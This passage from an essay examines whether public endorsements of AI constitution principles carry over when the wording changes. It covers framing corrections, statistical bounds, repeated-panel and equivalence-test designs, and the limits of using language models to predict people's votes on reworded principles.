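On the last view, people endorse nothing firm until they have deliberated. If many quick answers are non-attitudes or depend on whatever the question brings to mind, preserving them through a rewording is pointless. Konya and colleagues define *will* as desires that people have deliberately considered, and their participants discussed relevant experiences and trade-offs before proposing anything. Huang and colleagues also think deliberation could have produced "a more reflective public voice". However, people who have spent three months on a subject no longer resemble the public they stand for. Supporters can respond by presenting the result as what an informed public might think, and by checking it with another panel that gets a different briefing. A developer could also dismiss any inconvenient poll as insufficiently considered, so a rule about how much deliberation is enough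 is needed before anyone sees the answers.

Deliberation doesn't make later edits safer, because members who have argued for a week over whether a clause should use "never" or "rarely" may mind a change of wording much more than people who voted without much thought.

What people agreed to often indicates which view fits. Someone who agreed that users should avoid impulsive actions endorsed an aim and left the means open, so an expert may reasonably choose them. But if the person agreed that the AI should never do a certain thing, they restricted the means, and an expert who lifts that restriction to serve the aim better is overruling them, however good the expert's reasons are.

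### Correcting for framing

The views that favour aims or deliberation both allow a developer to discount some of what people said. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) raises doubts about such corrections but does not resolve them. The "true" values assumed to lie behind the distorted answers may not exist. A correction might also remove valuable information, or somebody might use it deliberately to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

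In the medical example, a company could cite genuine research on framing to dismiss a vote it disliked. A company planning to sell a health chatbot could argue that the word "advice" frightened the panel, that its members really wanted safe and accurate help, and that their vote for a ban was a framing effect. A company worried about lawsuits could as easily discount a vote in favour of medical advice.

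*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes testing principles for *faithfulness* by asking how people or machines might distort a principle's intent for malicious purposes. Such a test would help against a cynical company, but most people who correct an answer sincerely believe they are recovering what the respondent meant. A better protection is to choose the correction method before collecting the answers, apply it regardless of which side the answers favor, and publish the uncorrected result beside the corrected one. If two framings give opposite majorities, the developer should report a divided result rather than pick the framing it considers neutral.

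### The model as a second reader

A new wording that people find equivalent to the old one may still train a different model. *C3AI* offers some indirect evidence. Kyrychenko and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, use 185 principles to choose between pairs of responses, and compared its choices with those people had made in existing datasets. The model's choices matched people's more often under positive principles, such as choosing the "most reliable" response, than under negative ones, such as choosing the "least aggressive". The odds of a match were 27% higher, which raises the match rate by at most six percentage points.

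For a grader choosing between two responses, "most reliable" and "least unreliable" should mean the same thing. If the grader chose differently under the two wordings, that would resemble the gap between "forbid" and "allow" in people's answers. But the researchers compared principles that differed in content as well as wording, so subject matter could explain some or all of the effect.

The pattern changed after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on Anthropic's 58 principles, then had another copy of Llama-3-8B compare the trained model's responses with those of the starting model. The trained model did best on negative principles about safety and worst on positive, abstract ones about ethics and rights. There were exceptions, including the lowest-scoring principle, which the researchers had classed as negative.

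The principle on medical advice may be a weaker example of the contrast than it seems. Responses chosen under it matched people's choices only 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance, yet the trained model beat the starting model on it in 62% of comparisons. The first figure may mean little, because the datasets covered all sorts of conversations and a principle about medicine gives no guidance on most of them. The second is weak evidence that the model learned caution from the principle's wording. The researchers trained another model on just 15 of the principles, leaving out the medical one, and it won 63.3% of its comparisons on medical caution.

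If a developer rewords one principle and the trained model behaves as before, the grader may have read both versions the same way, or other principles may have produced the behaviour in both cases. A cleaner test is to have the grader choose between responses on a fixed set of prompts and responses, first under the old text and then under the new, and count the choices that change. Running the old text twice shows how many choices would have changed anyway.

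The developer would need to repeat this test whenever it replaces the grader. Even on examples that the researchers wrote to test particular principles, Llama-3-8B picked the intended response only 90% of the time, and Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that other models may give different results. OpenAI made a similar concession about its Model Spec Ranker. Today's graders are far more capable and probably make fewer obvious mistakes, but two capable graders can still differ on where medical advice begins. A new grader can therefore cause a model's behaviour to stop matching what people endorsed, even if the text stays the same.

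### One principle and three rewordings

The table compares "The AI should not give medical advice" with three possible replacements. The first is the clarification that permits explaining facts but not diagnosing users or recommending treatments. The second is the 2023 starting statement about official professional advice. The third is the *C3AI* version of Anthropic's principle, which favours a response that avoids medical advice and any impression of medical expertise, and "focuses on discussing general questions about biology and medicine".

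| What should stay the same | Clarification | Starting statement from Huang and colleagues | Machine rewording from Kyrychenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Advice still banned, facts clearly allowed | Advice allowed if the AI doesn't pose as a professional | Advice discouraged, along with any air of expertise |
| Force | A ban with a permission added | A ban | A preference between two responses |
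| Scope | Only users, so perhaps not a friend they ask about | Law and other professions as well as medicine | Medicine, but the grader may apply it to any conversation |
| Alternatives in view | Facts in place of advice | Informal advice in place of official advice | A general explanation in place of advice |
| People's understanding | Clearer, though the line between fact and recommendation can blur | "Official" may suggest a signed prescription | Written for a grader and harder for people to judge |
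| Model's reading | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing against the original sentence |

A user might ask whether to take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Under the original wording, the model shouldn't recommend taking it or avoiding it. The clarification lets the model explain that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, as long as it leaves the decision to the user and their doctor. The starting statement would allow "I'd avoid it, but I'm not a doctor", which is the kind of reply the panel voted against. Under the machine rewording, a short lecture on how the two drugs work could rank above "Ask your pharmacist before you take it", although the second reply is probably more useful.

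That last result comes from a small slip. Anthropic's principle had the exception that it is "ok to discuss general questions", and the rewording turned this permission into something the grader should look for. Anthropic's principles on legal and financial advice had similar exceptions. The legal one was reworded as "still answering general questions", which is also close to a requirement, while the financial one kept the word "okay". The rewording model was instructed to preserve the meaning as far as possible, and the researchers checked all 185 results by hand and judged that 88.5% needed no changes.

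Most of the panel's endorsements would probably carry over to the clarification, and a developer could reasonably adopt it after asking a sample of members whether they had meant to ban facts. The machine rewording needs its permission restored, and even then the change from a ban to a preference is large enough to put to the panel. The starting statement needs a new vote because it permits what the old sentence prohibits. This is true even if doctors believe that informal advice does patients more good than silence, because the panel was asked about a ban and voted for one, and its members may have known that some users would go without good advice. Someone who thinks that people endorse only aims might disagree in that case.

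## Calculating how much agreement survives a rewording

Suppose a developer shows "The AI should not give medical advice" to one random half of a panel and the clarified version to the other half, and 80% endorse the old text while 70% endorse the new one. The share of original endorsements that carry over could then be anywhere from five in eight to seven in eight. To narrow that range, the developer needs either an assumption about how people respond to wording or a second round of questions.

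### Limits set by two percentages

Call the old text A and the new text B, and let pA and pB be the shares of people who would endorse each. The share who would endorse both can't be larger than the smaller of the two, which is 70% here. For the lower limit, it helps to count rejections. If the 20% who reject A and the 30% who reject B are entirely different people, half the panel rejects one text or the other, and only 50% would endorse both. Dividing by pA gives the share of A's endorsers whose endorsement carries over:

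max(0, pA + pB − 1) ÷ pA ≤ share carried over ≤ min(pA, pB) ÷ pA

In the example, the limits are 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5% and 70 ÷ 80 = 87.5%. The zero applies when pA and pB add up to less than 100%, because the two sets of endorsers then need not overlap.

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) derives them for treatments with a yes-or-no outcome. A drug trial, like a split ballot, puts each person in only one group. It shows how many patients recover with the drug and how many recover without it, but not how many would recover in both cases.

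| Texts compared | Endorse A | Endorse B | A's endorsers who would endorse B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical rule and its clarification (invented figures) | 80% | 70% | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| Rugg's "not allow" and "forbid", 1941 | 75% | 54% | 39% to 72% |
| "Not allow" and "forbid" a communist's speech, 1989 | 35% | 34% | 0% to 97% |
| Two very popular principles (invented figures) | 95% | 93% | 93% to 98% |

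The 1989 figures, which Frankovic cites as a case where wording made no significant difference, produce the widest range in the table. The percentages alone allow the 35% and the 34% to be different people, though hardly anyone would believe that. The range is narrow for very popular principles because few people reject either version. This helps a public constitution, which consists mostly of statements that nearly everyone likes.

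A larger split ballot would measure pA and pB more precisely but would not close the gap between the limits. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that randomisation can't tighten the bounds, because it doesn't show how one person's two outcomes are related. Knowing more about the respondents sometimes can, and *What's the Harm?* (2022) applies the bounds separately to each group of people with the same known characteristics. Suppose half the panel uses chatbots daily, and 95% of these users endorse the old medical rule but only 50% endorse the new one. Among the others, 65% endorse the old rule and 90% the new one. The overall figures are still 80% and 70%, but now at most 50% of the daily users and 65% of the others can endorse both. The upper limit on the share carried over drops from 87.5% to 72% because support falls in one group and rises in the other. If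 support had fallen by ten points in both groups, splitting the panel would have made no difference.

### People whose answer doesn't depend on the wording

Economists apply a stricter test to answers that change with presentation. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, define a *frame* as information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot. In their model, a person ranks x above y only if they choose x under every frame. Bernheim and Rangel use a similar rule in *Beyond revealed preference*, where someone unambiguously chooses x over y if, roughly, they never pick y when x is available. By this standard, a person in Rugg's experiment supports restricting speeches only if they would both forbid them and refuse to allow them, and someone whose answer would change with the wording counts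 for neither side.

Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. "Forbid" and "not allow" can reasonably be treated as two frames for one policy. The two sentences about respect differ in relevant information, so if somebody accepts only one of them, a developer shouldn't set aside that person's opinion as unstable.

The standard seems to require both answers from each person. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to manage with one, on the assumption that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. For Rugg's experiment, this means that the harsh word "forbid" may put some people off a restriction but never attracts anyone to it. So the 54% who said "forbid" would also have refused to allow the speeches. Likewise, the 25% who were willing to allow them would also have declined to forbid them.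 Because chance decided who got which question, the two shares can be added:

share who are consistent = 0.54 + (1 − 0.75) = 0.79

share of these who favour the restriction = 0.54 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.68

The other 21% give answers that depend on the wording. The assumption also determines how many endorsements carry over. If everyone who would forbid would also refuse to allow, 72% of endorsements carry over, which is the upper limit in the table.

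The assumption fails if some people move the other way, and Rugg's experiment probably included a few. A person who agrees with whatever an interviewer proposes would say yes to forbidding the speeches and yes to allowing them. If 10% of the sample were like this, in line with the usual estimate of acquiescence, they would be counted in both the 54% and the 25%. Removing them leaves 44% and 15%, so only 59% of the sample is consistent, and 75% of those people favour the restriction. Goldin and Reck show that people who move against the frame always pull the estimate towards one half, so support among consistent respondents is at least 68% and could in principle be 100%.

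The assumption that everyone affected moves the same way can fail badly. *Using Randomization to Learn About Framing Effects on LGBTQ Rights Questions* (Greenberg, Huff and colleagues, 2021) reports that 1,100 American adults in a telephone survey were mistakenly asked twice whether small businesses may refuse to serve gay or lesbian people on religious grounds. Support was 38% when the question came among others on LGBTQ issues, and 30% when it came among questions about refusing service to other groups, such as African Americans and Jews. If everyone affected had moved the same way, about 8% would have changed their answer, but 29% did.

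Goldin and Reck's method would have estimated that 92% of people were consistent and that 33% of those people favoured allowing refusals. The true figures were 70% and 30%. The method therefore came close on what consistent people think but overestimated their share by 22 percentage points, and that share matters more for endorsements. Only a little over half of those who favoured refusals the first time did so again (21 of 38 percentage points), although the two totals alone would have allowed up to 79%. Some of the changes may be due to the questions' different answer scales, and some people would have changed their answer even to an identical question. But ordinary wavering also moves some people against the frame, so the assumption that nobody moves that way is rarely strictly true of loosely held opinions.

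A common precaution is to give each wording to half the sample and average the results, which for Rugg's figures gives 64.5%. Goldin and Reck (2016), in *Framing Effects in Survey Research*, show that this average is biased. They show that their own estimate is also biased when the rewording moves people in different directions, but less so. If a rule needed two-thirds support, Rugg's restriction would fail on the average but pass among consistent respondents.

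It would be wrong, though, to announce that 68% of the public wants the restriction. That figure leaves out the fifth of the sample whose answers depend on the wording, and the rule would apply to them too. They may also differ from the rest. In data on company pension plans, Goldin and Reck found that the employees most easily swayed by the default option were also more likely to want to enrol. Under the one-direction assumption, support in the whole population could be anywhere from 54% to 75%. Without it, the range is 29% to 100%, so most people might oppose a restriction that won a majority under both wordings. Support as low as 29% is far-fetched, because 71% of the sample would have to switch with the wording. But a majority could oppose the restriction if only about 29% switched, as many as in the survey on refusing service, provided that practically all of them really opposed it.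 A cautious developer could report that at most 54% of everyone would support the restriction under both wordings, which requires no assumption about the direction in which people move.

### The cost of merging and the effect of a cut-off

The same arithmetic applies when a drafter joins two statements. If 80% of people agree with each statement, 20% reject each. If nobody rejects both, only 60% agree with both. If the two opinions are unrelated, the figure is 64%, and it reaches 80% only if the same people reject both. With three statements at 80%, as few as 40% may agree with all of them, and with five, it is possible that nobody does.

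The loss is larger under group-aware consensus, which multiplies the rates of agreement in the opinion groups. If two statements each have 86% agreement in both groups, each scores 0.74, enough to pass the cut-off of 0.723 that Huang and colleagues used. But as few as 72% of each group might accept both statements, which would give a score of 0.52. It would be hard to tell from the 2023 votes whether this happened, because participants voted on only about 38 of the 275 statements. If the platform had shown statements at random, only about 19 people would have voted on both statements in any particular pair.

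Someone might accept a merged principle despite disliking one half of it. Fowler's experiment on injuries in car accidents also suggests that people overlook parts of a long question. A merged principle may therefore get more support in a poll than the arithmetic predicts, but that extra support shouldn't reassure a developer much.

When a statement must reach a cut-off score, a rewording that lowers agreement slightly can cause a rule to be dropped. A statement with 88% agreement in each of two groups scores 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 and passes. If a rewording lowers agreement to 83% in each, the score is 0.689 and the statement fails. When support is equal in both groups, the dividing line is 85%. A drop in only one group can also make the statement fail, since 88% in one and 82% in the other gives 0.722.

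Chance could do the same without any rewording. With about 139 votes per statement, the margin of error around 85% agreement is roughly six percentage points. The score depends on separate estimates for each group, which are less precise. If the groups were equal in size, each estimate would rest on about 70 votes and have a margin of error of more than eight points. A score of 0.72 could then easily be 0.62 or 0.82. The median score was 0.70, so the cut-off was close to the middle of the list, where many statements probably had similar scores.

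Selecting the statements with the highest scores also favours those that were lucky in who voted on them. If a developer asks a new sample to vote on the selected statements in the same words, agreement will on average be a little lower than before. A developer who tests only the reworded versions could mistake this drop for an effect of the rewording, so the new sample needs to vote on the original wording too.

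### Asking the same people twice

The developer can measure directly how many endorsements carry over by asking the same people about both texts. It can then count those who accept both, only one or neither, and needs no bounds. However, people give different answers to the same text on different days, so not every change is due to the rewording.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of wavering in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They had 30 people in one study and 82 in another choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of the choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the layout. On the contested choices, people departed from their own usual answer around 10% to 18% of the time. On the uncontested choices in the larger study, where more than 90% of people agreed, they departed from it 1% of the time or less. Two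 answers picked at random from the same person for the same choice would differ more often than this, because either could be the unusual one. For the contested choices in the larger study, they would differ roughly one time in five.

A developer who saw a fifth of a panel change its mind after a rewording might therefore be looking at no wording effect at all. This is why a test needs a baseline in which some people see the original text twice. A simple design divides the panel at random into four groups:

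| Group | First text | Later text | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original | Ordinary wavering and real changes of mind |
| 2 | Original | Reworded | The same, plus the effect of the rewording |
| 3 | Reworded | Original | Whether the order matters |
| 4 | Reworded | Reworded | How stable answers to the new text are |

Suppose 92% of the original endorsers in group 1 agree again, and 81% of those in group 2 accept the reworded principle. Group 2 has lost 19% of its endorsements, but only about 11 points of that loss are due to the new wording. The baseline should come from the same principle, or at least one that is about as contested. A principle on courtesy will probably have a much steadier baseline than one on erotica. Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often on choices they considered difficult or took longer over, so response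 times may help identify which principles most need a baseline.

Memory causes a different problem, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to save effort or to appear consistent. Rettig, Blom and Höhne (2023), in *Memory Effects*, asked members of a German online panel about environmental issues and returned to the same questions at the end of the survey, about 20 minutes later. In 61% of cases, people could reproduce their exact answer on an 11-point scale, though some of these matches came from firm opinions or chance rather than memory. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, found almost the same rate, 60%, and estimated the part due to memory at 17%. A vote to agree or disagree is presumably easier to remember than a point on a scale.

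People are less likely to remember their first answers if the second survey comes later. In an older Dutch study, about 70% repeated their answer correctly after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) reports a follow-up with the German panel after four months. Some people still remembered their answers, especially extreme ones, but far fewer than within a single survey, and Rettig and Struminskaya consider the risk low after such a gap. AI changes a lot in four months, and some participants will have changed their minds by then. Group 1 accounts for this, because changes of mind unrelated to the wording should show up there as well.

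Comparing the two groups can't fully correct for memory. People in group 1, who see the same sentence again, may recognise it and repeat their vote, while those in group 2 consider the new sentence afresh, which would make the wording effect look too large. The effect could also look too small, because people in group 2 may not notice a slight edit and may repeat a vote they would have changed on a closer reading.

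### Showing that two wordings are close enough

A developer who can't wait four months may have only a split ballot, and will hope to report that the rewording made no significant difference. This means only that the data can't rule out a difference of zero, and data from a small survey can't rule out a large difference either. If 80% of 100 people endorse the old text and 79% of another 100 endorse the new one, the difference is far from significant, but the true loss could be as large as ten points. If a non-significant difference is enough for approval, a developer can make approval more likely by surveying fewer people.

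An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof by requiring the developer to show that the true difference is small. The developer first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference it will accept as too small to matter. It then usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies inside the margin. With a margin of five points and the same results of 80% and 79%, 100 people per half would give an interval for the loss of about −8 to +10 points, so the rewording would fail. With 1,100 per half, the interval would be about −2 to +4 points, and the rewording would pass.

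By this test, YouGov's experiment on a pause in AI development did not show that its three wordings were equivalent. Two of them differed by four points, and the interval for that gap extends to about ten points.

The number of people needed in each half is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected level of agreement and d is the margin. The figure 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a rewording whose true effect is right at the margin. The figure 1.282 gives a rewording with no effect at all an 80% chance of passing. With p = 0.80 and d = 0.05, n comes to about 1,100 per half, or 2,200 people for one principle. A three-point margin raises the requirement to about 3,000 per half, and a ten-point margin lowers it to about 275. The sample must also be larger if the rewording has a small, tolerable effect. If it truly costs two points, a five-point test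 needs about 2,200 people per half for the same chance of success.

A developer who worries only about losing support can run a one-sided test with about 800 respondents per half. But a rise in support may also mean that people understand the new text differently, perhaps as a weaker rule, and a one-sided test would not detect that rise.

Five points is a convention, and the margin should depend on how much agreement a principle can lose and still meet the 2023 cut-off. A principle with 95% agreement in both groups can lose five points and still clear it comfortably, but one with 88% can lose only three. To test for a three-point loss or gain at that level, the developer would need about 2,000 people per half in each opinion group, or 8,000 people for one sentence. The developer should fix the margin before seeing the results, because almost any rewording will pass if they can widen it afterwards.

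A reworded principle can pass the test even if many people would change their answer, because gains and losses in support can cancel out. A split ballot can show that the new wording is about as popular as the original, but the four-group design is needed to find out whether the same people support both.

### Many principles, several groups and more than one language

The public constitution of 2023 has 75 principles. If a developer tested all of them for a significant difference at the usual 5% level, and none of the edits had any effect, about four would look harmful by chance. Equivalence tests can instead pass harmful edits. If 20 rewordings each lowered agreement by exactly the margin, we would expect one to pass. With the sample sizes above, the tests would also fail to clear about 15 of 75 harmless edits.

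A developer can reduce the chance of any bad edit passing by making each test stricter, but dividing the 5% risk among 75 tests raises the sample from about 1,100 to about 2,600 per half. Even without this correction, testing 75 principles with a five-point margin would take about 4,300 people if each cast 38 votes, as participants did in 2023. That is more than four times as many people as took part in the original exercise. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on principles close to a cut-off and on edits that change a rule's force or scope. A developer could also test a type of edit by pooling the results for, say, all 28 principles that became instructions to do the "least" of something. The pooled result would be precise, but because it is an average, it could hide a large loss of agreement on a single principle.

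Averages across people can hide damage in the same way. If a rewording gains ten points among younger people and loses ten among older people, a test on the whole sample may find the two texts equivalent. To check each group separately, the developer needs a full-sized sample from each. OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries averaged 53 people per country. With 53 people, the margin of error around 80% agreement is about 11 points, even without splitting them into halves. Testing for equivalence within five points in all 19 countries would need over 40,000 participants.

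Even with enough people, groups may answer differently either because they disagree about the principle or because they read the sentence differently. A question has *measurement invariance* if people who hold the same view give the same answer whichever group they belong to. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks don't detect a failure of invariance. The developer should keep a disagreement about the principle as a finding, but should fix a sentence that groups read differently.

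Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, among other methods, an analysis of *differential item functioning*. The researcher matches people from different groups on their answers to related questions and then compares their answers to the doubtful one. For example, the German word "Sicherheit" means both safety and security, so a translation of "The AI should put safety first" could make some German speakers think of hackers or burglars instead of dangerous advice. Suppose the researcher compares German and English speakers who accept the same four out of five other statements about avoiding harm. If 90% of the German speakers endorse the sentence and only 75% of the English speakers do, the translation may be the reason. Interviews can then establish what people had in mind. But if the five matching statements are also badly translated, people who gave the same answers to them may hold different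 views. A developer who plans to ask in several languages should therefore begin with a few plain statements and check, in interviews, that people understand them in the same way everywhere.

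## Predicting agreement with new wording instead of asking

Testing one reworded principle with a five-point margin takes about 2,200 people, so developers have a reason to let a language model predict the votes instead. The model reads what a participant has already written or voted on, then estimates how that person would judge the new wording. It can repeat this for every participant and every draft at little cost. The predictions might show which edits are likely to lose support, but they aren't endorsements, because no one has agreed to the new wording. Models can predict people's opinions on new questions moderately well, but there is much less evidence that they can predict how people respond when an editor changes a few words.

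### How generative social choice scores a statement

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents the most fully developed method, which combines voting theory with a language model that writes new statements and predicts what people would think of them. An early pilot covered how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and a trial in August 2024 covered abortion policy. In the abortion trial, 100 US residents answered four open questions and summed up their position in three sentences. They also rated how well each of five sample statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating.

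To predict a person's rating of a new statement, the researchers gave all of that person's answers to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They told it that it was helping a user fill out an opinion survey and should guess the user's next answer, which had to be one of the seven ratings. They didn't simply take the model's top choice but averaged over the probabilities it gave to all seven:

score(i, s) = ∑ r × P(r | i's answers, s), summed over the ratings r from 0 to 6

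If the model gives a 60% chance to a rating of 5 and a 40% chance to a 4, person i's score for statement s is 4.6.

Fish and colleagues used these scores to build a slate of five statements, each standing for 20 of the 100 people:

1. GPT-4o writes candidate statements for groups of people with similar opinions, and the procedure picks the candidate with the highest 20th-best score.
2. The 20 people with the highest scores for that statement are its supporters, and they leave the pool.
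3. The procedure repeats this with the remaining people until five statements cover everyone.

If the scores are exact and the model always finds the best possible statement, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation*, which means that no group of 20 or more people can all rate some other statement at a certain level or higher while all rating the statement assigned to them below that level. To see why, suppose 20 people would all give the same statement a 5. While all of them are in the pool, the procedure could choose that statement, so whatever it chooses must also have at least 20 people at 5 or higher. The first of the group to leave the pool therefore gets a statement they rate at 5 or higher. The other 19 may get statements they rate lower, because the condition only requires that at least one member of the group get a statement they rate that highly.

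*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes this as the only method at the time with provable guarantees of representation, but the proof assumes a perfect model. In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much of the guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes. If every score is within β points of the truth, a more elaborate procedure can still leave a group with statements up to 2β points worse than one they would all prefer. The error can double because the model may underrate the statement the group wants and overrate the one it gets. With β = 1, people who would all give some statement a 6 might rate their own at only 4. If the statements the model writes attract only 80% of the supporters that the best one would, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 to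 be sure of representation.

Boehmer and colleagues also proved that no procedure relying on such scores can avoid the loss of 2β in the worst case. A single prediction that is three points off makes β at least 3, so on a scale from 0 to 6 the guarantee allows a loss as large as the whole scale. Their simulations did much better than the worst case, but a developer who cites the guarantee needs to know the largest prediction errors as well as the average.

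The guarantee also doesn't transfer directly to a model constitution. A slate can contain contradictory statements because each represents a different fifth of the public, whereas every principle in a constitution applies to everyone. A developer could still borrow the scoring.

### How the predictions compared with people's ratings

Fish and colleagues tested the scores by hiding one of a person's five ratings and predicting it from the rest of their answers. The average error was 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, the scores put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. The figure was 83.3% when two people had rated the same statement, so the model had learned something about individuals as well as which statements were popular.

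The slate also did well with a new sample of 100 people. The researchers matched each person to one of the five statements, assigning 20 people to each and making the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". But 78 said the same of a slate that GPT-4o wrote in a single step from everyone's answers, so much of the success didn't depend on the scoring. The result also doesn't test predictions about individuals, because the people who supplied the answers never rated the finished slate.

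The main weakness of this evidence, when applied to rewording, is that the hidden statements took different positions on abortion, from legal and accessible to illegal. It is easy to predict that someone who has written at length that abortion ends a human life will dislike the statement that it should be accessible. It is harder to predict whether someone who accepts "The AI should never give medical advice" would also accept "The AI should rarely give medical advice", and they may have written nothing relevant to the difference.

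### Filling in missing votes on Polis

On Polis, *vote prediction* means estimating how a participant would vote on one statement from their votes on others. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) considered using Anthropic's Claude for this. Prediction could fill in missing votes, and participants in the 2023 constitution experiment left about 86% of the possible votes uncast. But when Small and colleagues listed uses of language models from safest to most speculative, they put vote prediction last, and they insisted on keeping human feedback.

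A missing vote is also easier to predict than a vote on a reworded statement. If a participant skipped a statement, hundreds of others may have voted on it, and the votes of those who usually agree with the participant are good evidence of how the participant would have voted. Nobody has voted on a reworded statement, so the prediction depends entirely on how the model interprets the new wording.

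Boehmer and colleagues checked their scores against real Polis votes from Bowling Green, Kentucky. For 84% of 51 participants, GPT-4o gave a higher average score to statements the person had voted for than to those they had voted against. A second version of the prompt did equally well. But the two versions hardly agreed on the size of the gap between each person's two averages (a correlation of 0.13), and for eight people they disagreed on which average was higher. Boehmer and colleagues welcomed this as a sign that the two measures were independent. For a developer who wants to know what a particular participant thinks, it is more of a warning, because the prediction can depend on which prompt is used.

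They also noticed that language models tend to rate short, generic statements too favourably, and had to correct for it. Merging or generalising principles often produces such statements, so without a correction, a predictor could show support rising as an edit removes the details that people cared about.

### Simulated respondents in 2026

The most careful recent test is by Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They simulated each of 1,271 people who had taken a 2025 Baltimore-area survey, using the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then answered 22 questions that were new for 2026 as each person. The researchers registered its predictions before the new survey began, so the model could not have seen the results in training.

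The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two simple statistical methods. Two random halves of the real sample agreed almost perfectly (0.98), so the remaining error came from the model. The typical error was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question that is six percentage points, which is more than a five-point equivalence margin. Some errors were far larger. For example, the simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, when only 37.5% had. Errors might partly cancel if a developer compares predictions for two versions of a sentence, but Bafna and colleagues tested new questions, not rewordings.

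Other results are less encouraging. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested simulated respondents modelled on real people. They report errors of about two points on much-polled questions, such as approval of Donald Trump, and up to 12.8 points on newer ones. Their firm, Verasight, sells surveys of humans, so it has an interest in the result. But Aaron Smith (2026) reached a similar conclusion for the Pew Research Center in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, which found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026) also reports, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Most principles in a public constitution are already popular, so overstating agreement would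 make many edits look safer than they are.

Predictions for individuals show a similar imbalance. The models in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which had extra training for the task, correctly predicted which of two policies a person would prefer about 70% to 77% of the time. They were more accurate for people who were younger, liberal or college-educated.

### Whether models react to wording as people do

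A model can predict people's views on a subject accurately and still fail to predict how a change of wording affects their answers. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2. They altered Pew survey questions in five ways that tend to shift people's answers, such as inviting agreement, using "forbid" or reversing the order of the options. They also made three kinds of change that usually don't affect people's answers, such as adding typos. A model that behaved like people would change its answers after the first five kinds of change but not after the other three.

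No model followed the human pattern on all five kinds of rewording, and all of them reacted significantly to some of the misspellings. Models trained on human feedback, a standard step in making a chatbot, generally reacted less to changes of wording and more to misspellings than the versions without that training. A model's ability to match the public's opinions was also a poor guide to whether it reacted to wording as people do. A developer therefore can't assume that a predictor that does well on ordinary opinion questions will also handle rewordings.

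The study is limited because the models answered without any information about a particular respondent. Tjuatja and colleagues also compared the models' answers with tendencies known from earlier research, not with people's answers to the same altered questions. Some pairs of questions differed in meaning as well as wording. One version called voting "a privilege" that can be limited, and the other called it "a fundamental right" that should not be forbidden, so a person could sensibly answer the two differently.

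Newer models seem better at predicting the results of survey experiments, though not reliably. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulations predicted such effects about as well as human forecasters. Given Fowler's results, that may not be good enough for predicting the effects of wording. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) repeated an experiment on how accurate people judge information to be. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but their sizes varied by model. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) points out that simulated respondents still give systematically different answers to prompts with the same meaning.

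If a model overreacts to trivial changes, the developer wastes money asking people about harmless edits. If it underreacts, the developer concludes that endorsements carry over when they don't. Underreaction is a particular risk with a prompt like the one Fish and colleagues used. Given that someone voted for "AI should be respectful", a model is likely to predict that they would also vote for "Choose the response that is most respectful". Most people probably would vote for both, so the model will usually be right, but it will miss the people who endorse only the original wording, and those are the people the developer needs to find.

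### What a validation has to include

A developer should test a predictor on rewordings judged by the same real participants who judged the originals. Neither the predictor nor its designers should have seen the votes on those rewordings. Famous examples are unsuitable because a model's training data probably includes the result of comparing "welfare" with "the poor", so the model could repeat that result without being able to predict another. Registering the predictions before the vote, as Bafna and colleagues did, ensures that the model can't have seen the results.

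The predictor has to do better than guessing that nobody changes their answer. Suppose 200 people endorsed the original text, and 170 of them accept the new wording while 30 reject it.

| Prediction | Right about | Rejections found | Predicted share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their answer | 170 people (85%) | 0 of 30 | 100% |
| 30 people change, 15 of them correctly identified | 170 people (85%) | 15 of 30 | 85% |
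| 60 people change, 25 of them correctly identified | 160 people (80%) | 25 of 30 | 70% |

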